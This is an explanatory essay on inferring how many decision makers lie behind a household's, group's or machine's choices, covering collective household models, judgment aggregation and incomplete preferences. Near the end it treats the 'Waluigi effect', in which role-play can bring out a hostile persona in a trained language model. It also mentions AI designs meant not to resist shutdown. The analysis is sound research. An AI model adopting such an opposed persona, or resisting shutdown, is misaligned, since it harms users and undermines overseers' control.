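A couple that fails the test as one person may still be making sensible joint decisions. The collective model, which Pierre-André Chiappori introduced in 1988 and Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, put in a general form, treats a household as several people with their own preferences who reach an efficient joint decision. Efficient means that no affordable alternative would have made one of them better off without making another worse off. For two people, the household's choice in period t maximises

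U¹ + μₜU²

within its budget. U¹ and U² are the two people's utilities, and μₜ is the second person's bargaining weight relative to the first's, which may change from one period to the next. The model makes no assumption about how the partners bargain. Either partner may care about what the other consumes, and the economist need not know which goods they share.

Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2005), in *The collective model of household consumption*, turned this model into conditions on prices and total quantities alone. The economist tries to assign preferences between the observed bundles to the two members under these rules, where "prefers" means "likes at least as much":

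- If the household bought bundle i when it could have afforded j, at least one member prefers i to j.
- Each member's preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers i to j and j to k also prefers i to k.
- If the household bought i when it could have afforded j, and one member prefers j to i, the other must prefer i to j.
- If the household bought i when it could have afforded j and k together, and one member prefers j to i, the other must prefer i to k.
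- The household never pays more for a bundle than the price of another that both members prefer to it. Nor does it pay more than the combined price of two bundles if one member prefers the first of them and the other member prefers the second.

If every possible assignment breaks a rule, two people bargaining efficiently could not have made the purchases. Eight observations allow up to 3⁶⁴ (about 3 × 10³⁰) assignments, because each preference may belong to either member or to both. In practice, far fewer need checking, because only observations involved in a violation of the ordinary axiom matter.

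Cherchye and colleagues give an example with three goods that fails.

| Period | Prices | Purchases | Cost | Cost of the other two bundles together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 2, 1) | (8, 2, 1) | 45 | 43 |
| 2 | (2, 1, 5) | (2, 1, 8) | 45 | 43 |
| 3 | (1, 5, 2) | (1, 8, 2) | 45 | 43 |

The partners here are called Anna and Ben. In period 1 the household could have afforded bundle 3, so at least one of them, say Anna, prefers bundle 1 to bundle 3. Likewise, at least one of them prefers bundle 2 to bundle 3. Suppose this is also Anna and not Ben. If she prefers bundle 2 to bundle 1, the household could have made her better off in period 1 by buying bundles 2 and 3 together, so its actual choice was efficient only if Ben prefers bundle 1 to bundle 3. If she prefers bundle 1 to bundle 2, the same reasoning about period 2 shows that Ben prefers bundle 2 to bundle 3. So in every case each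 partner prefers one of the first two bundles to the third. But in period 3 the household could have bought both of those bundles for 43 and had 2 left to spend, which would have made both partners better off.

Rejecting the model requires at least three goods and three observations. With only two goods, an economist can always suppose that each partner wants one of them, as in the earlier example. With only two observations, the economist can always suppose that one partner decided everything the first time and the other did the second time. Browning and Chiappori's version of the test, which works with smooth demand functions, needs at least five goods.

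If the model makes the usual assumption that members' preferences are convex, meaning roughly that they like mixtures at least as much as extremes, a household can pass these conditions and still not fit the model. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2008), in *An Afriat Theorem for the Collective Model of Household Consumption*, proved that without this assumption, a household passes the conditions exactly when it fits the model. They also proved that without it, purchases alone cannot show whether the partners share goods or consume them privately.

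All 148 Russian couples passed the test of the collective model, including the 31 that had failed as single decision makers.

### Would random shoppers have passed too?

This result means little if almost any purchases would have passed. To check this, Cherchye and colleagues simulated households that divided the real budgets among the goods at random, with about as many zero purchases as the real households made. They did this 1,000 times for each couple. The share of simulated households that fail a test measures its power.

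The single-person test had a power of only 12.6%, meaning that 12.6% of random shoppers failed it, probably partly because eight observations leave few chances for a contradiction. Among the real couples, 21% failed, so the single-person model described couples worse than it described random shoppers. If the test is about as sensitive for people living alone, random shopping would have produced about 14 failures among the 108 singles, but none of them failed.

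The researchers tested special cases of the collective model in which one partner receives a given percentage of the budget and the other receives the rest. The partners may swap percentages from one observation to the next.

| Division of the budget | Real couples that failed, out of 148 | Simulated households that failed | Chance of at least one failure among 148 simulated households |
|---|---|---|---|
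| 50/50 | 31 | 12.63% | 100% |
| 49/51 | 16 | 10.17% | 100% |
| 47/53 | 5 | 5.89% | 100% |
| 45/55 | 1 | 4.05% | 99.9% |
| 40/60 | 0 | 2.15% | 96.3% |
| 30/70 | 0 | 0.77% | 68.8% |
| 0/100 | 0 | 0.05% | 7.5% |

An equal division has the same implications as the single-person model. The test is easier to pass with unequal divisions because a partner with little money can afford few alternatives, so their choice reveals little about their preferences. In the earlier two-good example, suppose a partner receives 40% of everything in the first period and 60% in the second. This partner has 2 to spend in the first period and could not have afforded the second period's share, (1.2, 0.6), which would have cost 2.4. The partner's two choices therefore do not contradict each other.

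The model in the last row assumes that one partner decides everything each time, though not always the same partner. Nearly all random shoppers pass this test, and any household that passes it also passes the general collective model, so random shoppers must pass the general model at least as often. The finding that no couple failed the general model is therefore almost no evidence that couples bargain efficiently.

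Cherchye and colleagues put more weight on the last column, because they would reject a model if even one household failed. The 40/60 division does well by this standard, since a sample of random shoppers would almost certainly have included a failure. This shows that the couples as a group did not shop at random, which is an easy standard to meet, but it provides little evidence about any one couple.

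Another way to compare the models is to subtract the real failure rate from the simulated one. The single-person model scores −8.3 percentage points, the 45/55 division +3.4 and the 0/100 division +0.05. On this measure, the best description is a couple whose shares shift only a little. A laboratory experiment by Bruyneel, Cherchye and De Rock (2011), reported in *Collective consumption models with restricted bargaining weights*, supports this. They asked pairs of people to spend a joint budget on wine, orange juice and M&Ms, and recorded who consumed what. Judging each model by fit and power together, they found that the most appropriate one let the bargaining weights vary to a limited extent.

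In the Russian study, the researchers also tried to raise the power by letting the division change only at the dates where a couple's purchases had violated the axiom. The power then rose above 10% for every division, and only three couples failed with a 30/70 division. But the dates came from the couples' own purchases, which probably gave the real couples an advantage over the simulated ones.

### Counting decision makers

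Economists can also look for several decision makers by examining how a household's purchases respond to prices. They arrange these responses in a table called the Slutsky matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the change in purchases of good i when the price of good j rises slightly and the household receives enough money to make up for its lost purchasing power. For a single person the matrix is symmetric, so a small rise in the price of tea changes purchases of coffee by as much as an equal rise in the price of coffee changes purchases of tea.

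In a couple, a price change can also shift influence from one partner to the other. A rise in rents, for example, may make it harder for the partner who earns less to leave, and so weaken that partner's position. Browning and Chiappori showed that an efficient couple's matrix has the form

S = Σ + vwᵀ

Σ is symmetric, v lists how purchases change when the bargaining weight shifts, and w lists how each price shifts the weight. Every column of vwᵀ is a multiple of v, so the matrix has rank one. In an efficient household with k decision makers, k − 1 relative weights can shift, so the added matrix has rank at most k − 1. Using Canadian data, Browning and Chiappori rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone, and they could not reject the rank-one condition for couples.

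To estimate the rank, economists swap the rows and columns of S and subtract the result from S, which cancels the symmetric part. For k decision makers, the remaining matrix has rank at most 2(k − 1), which is 0 for one decision maker, 2 for two and 4 for three.

*Household consumption choices in the presence of several decision makers* (Dauphin, El Lahga and colleagues, 2005) applied this method to 2,745 British families, each a couple with a child aged 16 or over. The data covered 11 categories of goods between 1982 and 1993.

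| Decision makers | Highest possible rank | Test statistic | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 349.39 | below 0.001 |
| Two | 2 | 204.03 | below 0.001 |
| Three | 4 | 42.50 | 0.211 |

The researchers therefore rejected one and two efficient decision makers but not three, which suggests that the child had a say.

A second way to count decision makers uses distribution factors and doesn't need price changes. Distribution factors are circumstances that affect the members' influence without changing their tastes or the total budget. Examples are divorce law, the ratio of men to women in the local marriage market and each partner's share of the household's income. Dauphin and Fortin (2001) introduced this method in *A test of collective rationality for multi-person households*.

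If two people make a household's decisions, there is only one relative weight. When prices and the total budget are fixed, the amount the household spends on food indicates that weight. Among couples who spend the same amount on food, the wife's share of the income should then not help predict how much they spend on clothes. If it does, there must be a second weight, and the economist also holds spending on a second good fixed. The number of decision makers is one more than the number of goods the economist has to hold fixed before the remaining factors no longer help predict spending.

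For the British families, Dauphin and colleagues used three factors based on the incomes of the husband, wife and child. The remaining factors still affected other purchases when they held spending on food fixed, but not when they held spending on both food and tobacco fixed, which again gives three decision makers.

The two counts agree, but they come from the same data and share some weaknesses. Each family appears in the survey only once, so the researchers had to pool families and assume that their tastes differ only in ways the model allows for. They also had to assume a particular mathematical form for demand, which the revealed-preference tests do not require. A child's income may reflect how much the child's wishes count, but it may also reflect age or a way of life that changes what the child wants.

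### How the count can go wrong

When several people's relative influence never changes, their joint choices look like one person's. If the weight μ is constant, U¹ + μU² is a single utility function. In the two-good example, suppose each partner always controls half of the budget. The household then buys (2.5, 1.25) in the first period and (1.25, 2.5) in the second. Each time the other bundle would have cost 6.25, more than the budget of 5, so the choices pass the single-person test. One person who always spent half the money on each good would have bought the same bundles. The 117 Russian couples that passed the test may therefore include many in which both partners have a say. To find a second decision maker in such a household, the economist needs an event that shifts influence, such as one partner losing a job.

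One person whose tastes change can make purchases that look like those of several people. The purchases (1, 2) and (2, 1) could come from someone who lives alone and develops a liking for the first good. The model in which the partners take turns deciding everything also fits a single person who switches between two sets of tastes, so purchases alone cannot distinguish such a person from partners who take turns.

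For the Russian couples, Cherchye and colleagues argue that bargaining is the better explanation because the singles' tastes appear to have been constant over the same years. Their argument depends on people in couples having equally constant tastes, but living with someone may change what a person likes. *It's complicated* (2026) develops a revealed-preference test of whether preferences are stable between singles and couples. Distribution factors, such as the partners' relative incomes, can also help distinguish the two explanations. If a couple's purchases swing back and forth with relative income, a shift in influence is more plausible than a change of taste.

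A household can appear to change its mind over time even though no member does and each member's influence stays fixed. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (2018) tests a model of couples in which each partner discounts the future at a constant rate, but their joint choices may be inconsistent over time. The data did not reject this model. An observer who treated such a couple as one person might wrongly conclude that it lacked self-control.

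Inefficient decisions can make the count of decision makers too high or too low. Lechene and Preston (2000), in *Departures from Slutsky Symmetry in Noncooperative Household Demand Models*, analysed couples who do not bargain. Each partner spends their own income, taking the other's spending as given, and can contribute to shared goods such as heating. If both contribute to every shared good, the matrix added to the symmetric part has a rank of at most 2, the same limit as for three people who bargain efficiently. If only one partner pays for some of the shared goods, the rank is likely to be higher. With some common utility functions, the asymmetry disappears and the couple looks like a single decision maker.

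As long as both partners contribute to all the shared goods, moving income from one to the other does not change what the household buys. The partner who gains income pays more for the heating and the other pays less. An economist who used relative incomes as a distribution factor would then find only one decision maker, while the household's response to prices might suggest three. Such a disagreement between the two methods would be a sign that the partners do not cooperate. In the British families, the distribution of income did affect purchases, which is evidence against this explanation in their case.

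Economists often assume efficiency because their tests rarely reject it, but some of these tests are too lenient. With two distribution factors, the usual test requires their effects to be in the same proportion for every good. If the wife's share of income affects spending on food twice as much as the ratio of men to women does, it must also affect spending on clothes twice as much as the ratio does. Dauphin, Fortin and Lacroix (2015), in *How Falsifiable is the Collective Model?*, point out that this test assumes every good responds to at least one factor, which is rarely true in the data. Their own test allows for goods that don't respond. It requires each good to respond to all the factors or to none, because the factors affect purchases only through the bargaining weight.

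Dauphin, Fortin and Lacroix applied both tests to poor households in rural Burkina Faso. For monogamous households, the usual test did not reject efficiency but the new one did. The new test also rejected it for households with two wives. An earlier study by the economist Christopher Udry had found that rural households there were inefficient in production too. A later version of their paper, *How falsifiable is collective rationality?*, added an informal review that casts doubt on much of the published evidence for efficiency. A count of decision makers that assumes efficiency is therefore less secure than the many passed tests in the literature suggest.

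### Radars, drones and language models

Engineers have adapted the collective tests to machines. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) describes how an observer can test whether several radars or drones are coordinating. Existing methods for inferring several agents' goals assume that the agents coordinate, whereas this one tests for coordination first. The observer records how each device responds as the constraints on the group change and checks whether any set of utility functions would make the joint responses efficient. *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Identifying Pareto-Efficient Coordination* (2025) turns this check into a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly, and extends it to noisy observations. *Multi-Agent Inverse Learning for Sensor Networks* (2025) applies the approach to drone networks.

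Observers of machines can record what each device does, which gives them an advantage over household economists, who usually see only total purchases. But passing the test does not show that the devices bargain with each other, because a central program that controlled all of them could produce the same efficient responses.

Researchers have mostly tested whether a single language model chooses consistently. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 in which GPT-3.5 divided budgets in tasks about risk, time, social preferences and food. The researchers scored its consistency with an index of how far the budgets would have to shrink for all violations to disappear. A perfectly consistent chooser scores 1. The household in the two-good example scores 0.8, because each time the bundle it passed over cost 4 out of a budget of 5. GPT-3.5 averaged above 0.997 in every domain,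 higher than people in comparable experiments.

These experiments used only two goods and relatively few budgets. A model could have failed the single-person test, but choices between two goods can never rule out two decision makers who bargain efficiently. Testing the collective model on an AI team would require at least three goods.

Later results suggest that a language model's consistency depends on how researchers present the choice. *Revealed Rationality* reports a 2025 experiment in which assigning a model a role, such as economist or biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with the axiom. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models respond coherently to the economic content of a question, but that irrelevant features also affect their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that results vary with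 the prompt, the model, its version and the domain. It also notes that the classical theory assumes a single agent with an explicit budget, whereas researchers who test language models treat the prompt as something like a budget and the generated text as the chosen bundle.

If an AI team's choices violate the axiom, the cause could therefore be either a change in wording or a shift of influence among subagents. An investigator can keep the wording fixed and vary something that should affect only influence, such as which component speaks first or, as with the automated firm, each component's share of a fixed budget. The low statistical power that limited the Russian study should be less of a problem, because language models can answer far more budget questions than a survey could put to a household.

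## Inferring goals from parts to whole and from whole to parts

In most composite agents, the goals of the whole differ from those of the parts. An exception is a household in which one person decides everything. An investigator who knows the goals of the whole or of the parts often wants to infer the other. An auditor may know what each component of an AI team is trying to achieve and want to predict what the team will do. An economist may know what a family buys and want to know who wanted it. Both need to know how the whole combines the judgements, preferences or probabilities of its parts.

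Knowing which agents are parts of which isn't enough to infer their goals. In Cartesian frames, the formalism by Garrabrant and others mentioned earlier, an agent and its environment each have a set of options, and one option from each set together determine what happens. A smaller agent is a subagent of a larger one if the smaller agent's choice, together with part of its surroundings, determines what the larger agent does. For one partner in a couple, those surroundings include the other partner. The definition covers only what each agent can do, not its goals.

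### Consistent judges and an inconsistent court

A court must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, the defendant is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's conduct would breach such a contract. The legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager described how three judges might disagree.

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
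| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

In the discursive dilemma, each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the judges vote directly on liability, they find the defendant not liable. If they vote on the two premises and derive the verdict, they find the defendant liable, even though two of the three judges reject that verdict.

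*Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit, 2002) gives another example, in which no member supports the group's conclusion. Three employees who own their company are considering giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that this makes sense only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so every condition gets two votes out of three, but all three employees oppose the sacrifice. If the company decides by voting on the conditions, it will buy the guard even though every employee thinks that is a mistake. An outsider reading the company's minutes would find a coherent argument that no employee accepts.

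The contradiction is harder to notice if the votes are months apart. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September against cutting anything else. Every member may have held consistent views throughout, but an observer could conclude that the party had changed its mind.

### The impossibility theorem

Majority voting isn't the only procedure with this problem. List and Pettit proved that any procedure that meets three conditions will sometimes give a group irrational judgements:

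- Universal domain: the procedure works for every combination of individual judgements, provided that each person's own judgements are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

Judgements are rational here if they are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete means, for each proposition under consideration, accepting either it or its negation, and consistent means never accepting both. Deductively closed means accepting whatever follows from the propositions accepted. The theorem applies to any group of two or more people judging two separate propositions P and Q, the combined proposition "P and Q", and the negation of "P and Q".

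The proof begins by noting that anonymity and systematicity together imply that the group's judgement on a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. In the court, let P be that there was a valid contract and Q that the defendant's conduct would breach it. Two judges accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true, so the court must accept all three propositions or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, but it has not accepted P.

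The proof extends to any larger odd number of judges if we add them in pairs, with one judge who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. In a group with an even number of members, half may accept "P and Q" and the other half may accept its negation. The group must then accept both of these propositions or neither, and either result is irrational.

### What a group can give up

A group that always reaches rational judgements must break one of the three conditions. Which one it breaks determines what an observer can infer about its members.

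Universal domain fails if the members disagree only in limited ways. List (2002), in *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, considers groups whose members can be lined up so that, for every proposition, those who accept it all stand to one side of those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, majority voting gives rational results, because the person in the middle is in the majority on every proposition and the group's judgements are therefore exactly that person's. An observer who sees the group's judgements learns all of the middle member's judgements, but much less about the members at the ends of the line.

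A group can break anonymity by giving one person the authority to decide, or to step in when the votes conflict. List and Pettit think that company directors have roughly this role, unless the shareholders revolt. An observer may learn nothing about the other members from such a group's judgements.

A group that breaks systematicity votes on some propositions and derives the rest, as the court does when it votes only on the contract and the breach. The propositions it votes on must be logically independent, or they could produce the same dilemma among themselves. Members may also disagree about which propositions to start from. An employee who is sure that the pay sacrifice is wrong might start there and conclude that one of the conditions is not met. An observer can infer majority support only for the propositions on which the group voted.

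The group can also keep all three conditions and give up completeness, endorsing only what a very large majority accepts. If there are k questions, a threshold above (k − 1)/k guarantees consistency. Fewer than 1/k of the members then reject each endorsed proposition, so at least one member accepts them all. Because that member's views are consistent, the group's are too. The court had three questions, so it would need a majority above two thirds. With three judges that means unanimity, so the court would settle none of its questions. List and Pettit expect that most groups with such a rule would get nothing done. But when a group that requires unanimity endorses something, an observer knows that every member accepts it.

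List and Pettit reject the option of giving up consistency or deductive closure, because such irrational judgements could hardly guide action. A party that votes on one issue at a time may still violate either requirement by accident.

How much a group has to give up also depends on how its questions are connected. *Propositionwise judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2009) identifies exactly which sets of propositions allow a group to decide each proposition separately and still meet further requirements, such as treating its members equally or giving none of them a veto.

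### Preferences that look like a committee's

A group's preferences raise a similar problem. Suppose Anna and Ben are sharing a pizza and will swap it for another only if both prefer the new one. Their utilities are as follows.

| | Pepperoni | Mushroom | Anchovy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Anna and Ben will both gladly swap mushroom for pepperoni. Anna vetoes any swap to anchovy, and Ben vetoes any swap away from it. So if they have mushroom or anchovy and someone offers them the other, they keep what they have.

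No utility function fits these choices. If refusing to swap in either direction meant that two pizzas were equally good, then mushroom would be as good as anchovy and anchovy as good as pepperoni, so mushroom would be as good as pepperoni. But the pair always swaps mushroom for pepperoni. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some choices between two options, it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. An observer can tell incompleteness from indifference by adding a small bonus to one option. If the pair were indifferent between mushroom and anchovy, a free drink with the anchovy would make it swap. But Anna still refuses, because a drink doesn't make up for the anchovy.

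The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that this kind of committee is a natural description of incomplete preferences in general. Wentworth and Lorell later summarised his argument in *Why Not Subagents?* as the claim that any system with incomplete preferences can be viewed as a committee or market of utility maximisers if nobody can exploit it through trade. Wentworth's main example was the financial market. Its traders only make exchanges they want, but which trades the market as a whole accepts depends on how wealth is divided among them, and therefore on the market's history.

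With a finite number of options and no circular preferences, the committee is easy to construct. The investigator writes down every complete ranking that agrees with the preferences the system does have and gives each ranking to one member. The members then agree unanimously on exactly the swaps that the system would make. Anna and Ben's only joint preference is for pepperoni over mushroom, which fits three rankings:

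- pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy (Anna's)
- anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom (Ben's)
- pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom

A third member with the last ranking would make no difference, because Anna or Ben already vetoes every swap that this member would oppose. An observer who already knows that the system is a committee of this kind can therefore infer from the pair's choices that it has at least two members, but not how many.

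### Would the members sign a contract?

Wentworth has since changed his mind about how stable such a committee is. He and David Lorell argue that its members have a reason to make agreements that turn it into a single utility maximiser.

Suppose Anna and Ben start with mushroom a quarter of the time and anchovy the rest. They then get one offer: anchovy if they have mushroom, or pepperoni if they have anchovy. Either way, one of them vetoes the offer, so Anna's expected utility is 0.25 and Ben's is 1.5.

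Under one possible agreement, Anna would no longer veto swapping mushroom for anchovy, and Ben would no longer veto swapping anchovy for pepperoni. They would then end up with anchovy a quarter of the time and pepperoni the rest of the time. Anna's expected utility would rise to 1.5, but Ben's would fall to 1.25, so Ben wouldn't agree to it.

Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. Suppose Ben's promise takes effect with probability one third. The chance of ending up with anchovy stays at 75%, because the pair gains anchovy a quarter of the time and gives it up a quarter of the time. The 25% chance of mushroom becomes a 25% chance of pepperoni, which both prefer. Anna's expected utility rises to 0.5 and Ben's to 1.75.

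After the draw, the pair's choices fit a utility function whatever the result. If Ben's promise takes effect, they rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If it doesn't, they prefer both pepperoni and anchovy to mushroom but won't swap pepperoni for anchovy or anchovy for pepperoni. Wentworth and Lorell treat this refusal to swap as equivalent to indifference for practical purposes.

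If this argument is right, a composite agent whose members can make binding agreements will come to look like a single agent from outside. Lasting incompleteness would then be a sign that something prevents such agreements. Wentworth and Lorell pose this as a challenge to economists who believe real markets don't behave like a single utility maximiser. If those economists are right, someone could earn money by arranging the missing contracts.

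Wentworth and Lorell describe their argument as informal and list several weaknesses. The members must share beliefs about which offers will come, or there may be no probability that suits them all. The members also, oddly, think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, so Anna vetoes anchovy even if accepting it would lead to pepperoni.

### Avoiding bad outcomes without a contract

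The philosopher Elliott Thornley had proposed using incomplete preferences to design AI systems that don't resist being shut down, so the argument threatened his proposal. He replied that the short-sighted veto causes the loss, not the incompleteness. He suggested a different rule, under which the agent never follows a sequence of trades if another available sequence gives a result that is better by at least one of its utility functions and no worse by the others. The agent may choose freely among the remaining sequences.

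Suppose Anna and Ben have mushroom and know they can swap it for anchovy, then the anchovy for pepperoni. Under Thornley's rule they won't keep the mushroom, because both prefer pepperoni. They may end up with either anchovy or pepperoni, and they still have no preference between the two.

Wentworth objected that agents usually don't know which trades will be available later. Thornley answered that they can use probabilities. If there is a 50% chance that someone will offer pepperoni after the pair has accepted anchovy, accepting gives Anna an expected utility of 1, the same as mushroom, and raises Ben's from 0 to 1.5, so the rule still requires them to accept. If the chance is 40%, Anna expects only 0.8, and the rule allows either choice.

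Petersen (2023) supports this reply with proofs in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The proofs are about an agent that chooses plans by a rule adapted from Bradley (2015). Bradley's paper, *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality doesn't require complete preferences. At each point, the agent considers the plans it now finds acceptable and picks any that was not strictly worse than another of these plans at an earlier point. Petersen proves that such an agent never follows a plan when it could foresee that another available plan was strictly better, even if it is uncertain about what will happen.

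Petersen also examines whether the agent's preferences would gradually become complete in practice. They don't if no new options appear. If unforeseen options keep appearing, some gaps may close, but never all of them. Suppose the agent can compare options within certain groups but not between groups. Under some further assumptions, the number of options among which it still chooses freely is at least the number of groups.

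A commenter objected that Petersen's rule merely completes the preferences at the start, because an agent that has picked a plan then acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan. Petersen's example is a mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but it could just as well have chosen the water. The two agree about what the agent does but disagree about whether its freedom at the start is what matters. To an outside observer, a single run will therefore look like the work of a utility maximiser. To detect the incompleteness, the observer has to start the system repeatedly from the same point and see whether it chooses different plans, which is easy with a team of AIs but hardly possible with a household.

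These replies show that incomplete preferences don't have to lead to bad outcomes. They don't show that Anna and Ben would be wrong to sign the contract if they do trade short-sightedly, and Thornley accepts that the designer of a short-sighted agent might want to complete its preferences. So complete preferences are no evidence that a system lacks parts with different goals, and incomplete preferences don't prove that its parts have failed to bargain.

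### Incomplete preferences in a single agent

Incomplete preferences don't show that a system has parts with goals. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) represents them by a set of expected utilities and connects them with models of people whose probabilities or utilities are imprecise. Such a person prefers one option to another only if it has higher expected utility under every probability and utility in the set. A committee whose members each have a veto can be described by the same mathematics, but here the "members" may only be estimates that one person cannot decide between.

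For example, a farmer thinks the chance of a drought is between 20% and 40%. A new crop would earn her 3 more than her current one in a drought and 1 less otherwise. Switching would cost her 0.2 on average if the chance is 20% and earn her 0.6 if it is 40%, so she keeps her current crop. If she were already growing the new crop, the same range would give her no clear reason to switch back. Like Anna and Ben, she keeps whatever she has. People may also fail to compare options because they haven't had time to work out the consequences, or they may be attached to what they have.

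An investigator can distinguish these causes by changing something that affects only one of them. A reliable weather forecast would settle the farmer's choice but not a disagreement about anchovies. If Anna swaps the anchovy for pepperoni as soon as Ben leaves, his veto was the obstacle.

### Combining probabilities

The pooling rule in the earlier holiday example, from Lee and colleagues, is a weighted geometric average of the members' probabilities. If Pᵢ(o) is the probability that member i gives to outcome o, the whole's probability is

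P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z

The weights β add up to one, and Z rescales the results so that the probabilities do too. The rule exactly describes neural networks that take a weighted average of the scores from several components before converting them into probabilities.

A member's welfare is its expected log-probability score, so member i gains from joining if

Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) > Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o)

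Both sides use the member's own scores. On the left the outcomes follow the whole's distribution, and on the right they follow the member's.

Calculating the holiday couple's scores takes four steps. One partner's distribution is 0.09 for the sea, 0.01 for the mountains and 0.90 for home. The other's is 0.01 for the sea, 0.09 for the mountains and 0.90 for home.

1. With equal weights, the geometric average for each trip is √(0.09 × 0.01) = 0.03, and for home it is √(0.90 × 0.90) = 0.90.
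2. These add up to 0.96. Dividing by 0.96 gives the whole's distribution, (0.03125, 0.03125, 0.9375).
3. Alone, each partner's expected score is 0.09 ln 0.09 + 0.01 ln 0.01 + 0.90 ln 0.90, or about −0.358.
4. In the couple, it is 0.03125 ln 0.09 + 0.03125 ln 0.01 + 0.9375 ln 0.90, or about −0.318.

Each partner's gain is therefore about 0.040. Lee and colleagues show that a member's gain also equals

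H(Pᵢ) − H(P) − KL(P‖Pᵢ)

H is entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole's distribution is from the member's. For the couple, the gain is 0.358 − 0.277 − 0.041. A member gains only if the whole's entropy is lower than the member's by more than the KL divergence.

This is an odd measure of welfare. Either partner could do better alone by always staying at home, which would score ln 0.90, or about −0.105. The gain comes from being more decided, and it doesn't show that the partners need each other to achieve it.

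A short calculation shows why two members with different distributions cannot both gain when there are only two outcomes. Suppose they stay at home with probabilities x₁ and x₂, where x₁ is the smaller, and the pooled probability is p. A member's gain works out as

(p − x) ln(x / (1 − x))

If x₁ is smaller than x₂, pooling raises the first member's probability of staying at home and lowers the second's. This helps the first member only if x₁ is above one half, meaning that member favours home, and helps the second only if x₂ is below one half. Both can't be true when x₁ is smaller than x₂, so pooling can't help both members. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 pool to about 0.79. The member at 0.6 gains and the member at 0.9 loses, although both would rather stay at home.

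Lee and colleagues prove that when there are three or more outcomes, there are groups of every size whose members can all gain, as the couple does. They also prove that some sets of agents can never all gain, whatever their weights.

The observer partly chooses the number of outcomes, and that choice affects the result. Suppose an observer records only whether the holiday couple stays at home. Both partners then have the distribution (0.90, 0.10), so pooling changes nothing and neither gains. If the observer instead pools first and then merges the trips, the chance of staying at home is 93.75% rather than 90%. At most one of these figures can be right about the couple, so the observer has to justify the choice of outcomes as well as the pooling rule.

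### The same whole from different members

Lee and colleagues prove that any whole in their model can come from any number of members greater than one, all different from each other and from the whole. For example, a different couple could replace the holiday couple. One new partner stays at home with probability 900/902 (99.8%) and takes each trip with probability 1/902. The other is indifferent and gives each outcome a probability of one third. With equal weights, the geometric averages are in the ratio 1 : 1 : 30, which gives (0.03125, 0.03125, 0.9375) again.

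The two couples look identical from outside, but in the original both partners gain. In the new one, the indifferent partner neither gains nor loses, and the other's expected score falls from −0.017 to −0.427. An observer therefore can't tell from the behaviour of the whole what its members want or whether they benefit from belonging to it.

An observer who knows the weights and the distributions of all members but one can find the remaining distribution by division. If two or more are unknown, many combinations fit the observed whole. Lee and colleagues prove that, for almost any known members, an observer can choose unknown members that combine with them to produce whatever whole was observed.

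Members may have parts of their own, and what benefits a member can harm one of its parts. Suppose that the partner with the distribution (0.09, 0.01, 0.90) is a pool, with equal weights, of two desires. One is mainly for the sea, with (9/11, 1/11, 1/11), and the other is overwhelmingly for staying at home, with (9, 1, 8100)/8110. This partner gains from being in the couple, as before, but the expected score of the desire for the sea falls from −0.60 on its own to −2.33 in the couple. Likewise, a merger can benefit every department of a firm without benefiting every team within those departments.

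### Opposed personas in language models

Lee and colleagues apply their model to what users of language models call the Waluigi effect. After a developer trains a language model to be helpful, it can become easier to get the opposite behaviour, for example through role-play. The effect is named after Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi.

In one account, a language model's output distribution is a geometric pool, or weighted geometric mean, of the distributions of several personas. Suppose training increases the weight of a helpful persona, "Luigi", while changing the overall output only slightly. If the personas similar to Luigi keep their weight, and Luigi's increase is large relative to the permitted change in output, then an opposed persona must also gain weight.

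Suppose a model pools three personas. A friendly one gives friendly replies 90% of the time, a hostile one 10% and a neutral one 50%. With weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the model gives friendly replies 50% of the time. If training moves 0.1 of the weight from the neutral persona to the friendly one, the model's rate of friendly replies rises to about 55%. To keep the rate at 50%, the hostile persona's weight would also have to rise to 0.3.

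The result depends heavily on the assumption that the output hardly changes. But developers train a model to be helpful in order to change its output, and if they allow the rise to 55%, the hostile persona doesn't have to gain anything. The model could also offset the increase by giving less weight to other friendly personas, but the simplest form of the theorem assumes that it doesn't.

Lee and colleagues also prove that, for a given small change in output, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it can reduce bad outcomes more than strengthening the friendly one alone. They present this as a theoretical baseline, not a claim about any particular model, and the main text reports no experiments. A test would need an independent way to identify the personas, since many different sets would produce the same output.

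### Which inferences hold

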